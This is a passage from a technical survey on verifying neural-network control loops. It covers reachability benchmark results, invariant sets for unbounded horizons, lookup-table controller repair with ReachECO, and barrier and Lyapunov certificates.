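| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s (30) | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50) | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s (20) | unsafe, 6.8 s | unsafe, 6.1 s | unsafe, 1.9 s |

All three tools also found that a second controller for the double pendulum is unsafe.

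The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. CORA took 33 seconds for the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, but almost seven minutes for the four-variable robot when its controller was trained the standard way. The robot's second controller has the same architecture but was trained on sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it in 2.3 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting ranges were a hundred times narrower.

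The docking benchmark has a linear plant, but its speed limit depends on the distance to the target through square roots. Sasaki and colleagues think this nonlinear limit is why nobody has solved the benchmark. CORA's computed set grew out of control, although simulated runs looked stable. JuliaReach found a proof in 7 seconds after halving the range of starting velocities. For the pole on a cart, Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the short control period causes the difficulty, because the analysis has to pass through the network 500 times to cover ten seconds of motion. Even the largest benchmark networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

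In the pilot-advice benchmark, the tools fixed one rule for choosing the acceleration instead of covering every choice a pilot has. The rule was either always the middle value or always the worst one, which brings the aircraft closest together. With the middle value, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved two of the four starting climb rates safe and found violations for the other two. With the worst value, only one was safe. Each proof took less than half a second, but they show less than the benchmark originally required.

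immrax assumes that the network adjusts its command continuously instead of once per period. Under this assumption it proved the cruise control benchmark in 0.12 seconds. For the single pendulum it found a violation, although the other three tools had proved the sampled version safe. The controller and the plant's equations are the same in both cases, so a proof for one kind of feedback says little about the other unless someone also bounds the difference.

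The solved benchmarks are essentially the same as in 2025. The main change is speed. JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### From a fixed horizon to unlimited time

Let R₀, R₁, R₂, … be the computed sets at successive sampling instants. If Rₖ₊₁ lies inside the union of R₀ to Rₖ, that union is an inductive invariant, because every state in one of these sets has its successor in the next set, and the successors of states in Rₖ are inside the union. If the enclosures of the motion between samples also contain no unsafe states, the loop is safe for unlimited time.

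Accurate sets may never pass this test. In the rounding section's example of a car holding a fixed distance, the deviation e follows e' = 0.8e + w. Suppose the disturbance w lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and e starts between 0.9 and 1. The exact lower end of e's range falls to 0.62, then 0.396, then about 0.217, and approaches −0.5 without reaching it, so each new set contains values that no earlier set did.

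If the program instead rounds every range outward to the nearest tenth, the lower end falls to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5. The ninth set then equals the eighth, from −0.5 to 0.9, and the proof is complete. Over-approximation makes false alarms more likely, but some of it may be necessary for an unbounded proof.

*Verifying reinforcement learning up to infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) presented the first method for proving neural-network control loops safe over unlimited time. The method encloses the reachable states in template polyhedra, which are sets bounded by flat faces whose directions come from a template. For each direction, an optimisation program determines how far the set extends, and a sequence of such sets can settle into an invariant. The method combines mixed-integer programming with interval arithmetic and can adapt the template. It supports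 ReLU networks and plants with linear, piecewise-linear or nonlinear equations, including sines and exponentials. One use the paper gives for the unbounded result is to show whether a controller stays safe beyond the length of its training episodes.

The choice of directions matters in the braking example. If the wall were at 1.01 instead of 1, leaving a small margin, a template with only horizontal and vertical faces would still fail, because it produces boxes and no finite number of boxes is enough. Adding the direction x + 2y lets the template express the invariant set with x ≥ 0, 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.5 and x + 2y ≤ 1. Set propagation therefore needs to find this slope, as IC3/PDR does.

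### Fixed points for piecewise-constant controllers

For controllers built from lookup tables, ReachECO reduces the second step of the propagation to a lookup, because each cell of the state space has a single command. After each control period, it cuts the enclosure along the cell boundaries and may merge boxes that lie in the same cell. Its test for unlimited time compares the boxes at the next sampling instant with those at the current one.

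If a box leads to an unsafe state, ReachECO tries other commands for its cell. Sometimes every command fails because the mistake happened earlier, as when a car is already too fast to stop. ReachECO then goes back one period and looks for a command that keeps the system safe for two periods, going back further if none exists. It can also record a "losing set" of states from which it has shown that no available command avoids a later violation. After each repair, it recomputes the reachable sets from the earliest period the repair affects.

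Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on three tasks. In cruise control, a car approaches another that drives at constant speed. The starting set contains gaps of up to 100 between the cars and covers about 96% of the region in which a collision is still avoidable. ReachECO repaired five controllers, and in every run the reachable sets reached a fixed point within 200 periods, so all five proofs hold for unlimited time. Verification and repair together took about 19 seconds when ReachECO was given only collisions as unsafe states and full braking as the sole substitute action. They took about 2 seconds when it was also given the exact boundary beyond which a collision is unavoidable.

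Retraining ReLU networks until N³V could verify them took about 29 minutes on average with the same boundary supplied. N³V checked a different kind of network, so comparing the times doesn't isolate the effect of the proof method.

The docking task uses a larger starting region than the competition benchmark and requires the craft to dock safely, with no 40-second limit. The computation ran for more than 850 control periods before all sets had reached the docking region. ReachECO verified three controllers, in 15, 23 and 65 minutes. The first needed changes in 5 cells, the second needed none, and the third, which had violated the speed limit in about a quarter of its simulated runs, needed changes in 3,309. The proofs cover the whole approach but count a craft as safe once it has docked. They also apply only to the lookup-table controllers, so the competition's tanh network is still unverified.

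In the third task, a car drives past two obstacles. The original controller had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but the computed set touched an unsafe state after three periods. ReachECO changed 39 cells and verified the result, taking 42 seconds in total. Kresse and colleagues don't claim a proof for infinite time in this task.

The main open challenge reported for ReachECO is handling higher-dimensional plants. The cruise control proofs involve only two state variables, the gap and the relative speed. The enclosures of the plant's motion are also coarse and specific to each task, so a new plant requires new work. ReachECO may also give up on a safe controller because the enclosures are too large.

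### Certificates with a chosen shape

Barrier and Lyapunov functions avoid the repeated propagation. A barrier function h assigns each state a number, and the candidate invariant is the set where h is at least zero. This set must meet the usual three conditions on an inductive invariant. In discrete time, the step condition is that h(x) ≥ 0 implies h(x') ≥ 0 for every successor x'. For example, h = 1 − x − 2y stays constant while the braking cart rolls forward.

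In continuous time, the usual condition limits how fast h may fall. For some positive constant α, every state in the set must satisfy

ḣ ≥ −α·h.

The closer the state is to the boundary, the more slowly h may decrease. Therefore, h(t) is at least h(0)·e^{−αt} and never becomes negative. The condition covers every moment, but its standard form assumes that the controller reacts continuously. A proof for a sampled controller also has to account for the delay, as the single pendulum shows.

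A Lyapunov function V works in a similar way, with the set V < ρ as the invariant. Network verifiers accept only boxes as input regions, and such a set is rarely a box. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, therefore rewrite the condition for a box B that surrounds it. Every state x in B must satisfy

V(x) ≥ ρ, or V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and x' lies in B,

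where κ is a small positive constant. The first alternative excuses states in the corners of the box that lie outside the set. Requiring V to decrease in the whole box would often fail even for a valid certificate. The last part is necessary because V might also be small somewhere outside the box, where nobody has checked it.

The decrease in V also allows for some disturbance. Suppose a disturbance can raise the next value of V by at most v. If V ≤ ρ, the next value is at most (1 − κ)·ρ + v, which is at most ρ when v ≤ κ·ρ. Rounding errors in the controller could be treated as a disturbance of this kind. The braking cart has no such margin because it only keeps h constant.

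*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) tests how well current methods check trained barrier functions. Its method computes linear bounds on the barrier network and its gradient over small pieces of the state space, and splits a piece when the bounds are inconclusive. The paper compares this method with the solver dReal.

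| Hidden layers of the barrier network | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | out of time |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | out of time |

The rows with equal layer sizes concern different plants. Two further examples included a choice of command; one took 6 seconds and the other 36 minutes, with about three million pieces. For such plants, a control barrier function proves that every state in the set has some safe command, but not that a particular network outputs such a command.

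Song and colleagues found invariant sets for fixed controllers with between 24 and 128 neurons, on plants with two, four and six state variables. For a pendulum and a cart with a pole, the sets' volume ranged from 3.7% to 150% of what experts had asked for. For an aircraft with six state variables, it was about 0.02%, so about one in 5,000 random states from the desired region would lie in the set. The aircraft's set extends at least about half as far as desired in five of the six variables, which suggests that it is a thin, curved sheet. The proof is valid but of little use unless the aircraft is certain to start inside the set.

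These proofs apply to a discretised model. Song and colleagues suggest enlarging the set by a bound on the plant's motion between samples and then checking that the larger set is still safe, but they did not include this step in their experiments.

Training can make certificates easier to check. Because the bounds from α,β-CROWN are differentiable, a training program can adjust the controller and its certificate to improve the bounds directly. In one quadrotor example that Li and colleagues cite, a model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

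### How the three families compare

The table compares model checking, set propagation and certificates, using results for trained controllers.

| | Model checking | Set propagation | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | unlimited if the search ends | fixed, or unlimited if the sets settle | unlimited |
| Motion between samples | needs a separate error bound | enclosed directly | covered in continuous time, usually with continuous feedback |
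| State variables | 4, in k-step checks for docking | 12 for a fixed horizon, 4 until docking, 2 for infinite time | 6 |
| Size of the controller | two layers of 20 units | one layer of 500 units | 128 neurons, or 270 with a hand-written envelope |
| Result of a failed proof | a run of the model | a confirmed run, or no answer | a state in which the certificate fails |

Set propagation is clearly ahead of model checking for a fixed horizon. Its lead is much smaller for unlimited time, where the larger examples rely on certificates or on controllers with a special structure. Part of the gap may exist because researchers have rarely run infinite-state model checkers on these loops.

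The families also differ in what an engineer learns from a failed proof. A counterexample to a certificate is a single state that the system may never reach, and it may only mean that the engineer should train a different certificate. Reachability tools can be more useful because they can confirm that a particular run is unsafe. CORA first simulates random runs, and if one looks unsafe, it rigorously encloses that run to rule out a numerical error. JuliaReach found the airplane violation by starting from the highest value of every uncertain variable, and confirmed that the plane leaves the permitted range within seven control periods.

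But this works only if a simulation happens to find the violation. In the car task, 1,000 runs found none, and Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the alarm after three periods came from a rare real collision or from loose enclosures. Bounded model checking would answer such a question for a ReLU network with a linear plant, but the car's sines and cosines would need piecewise-linear bounds, which could also raise false alarms.
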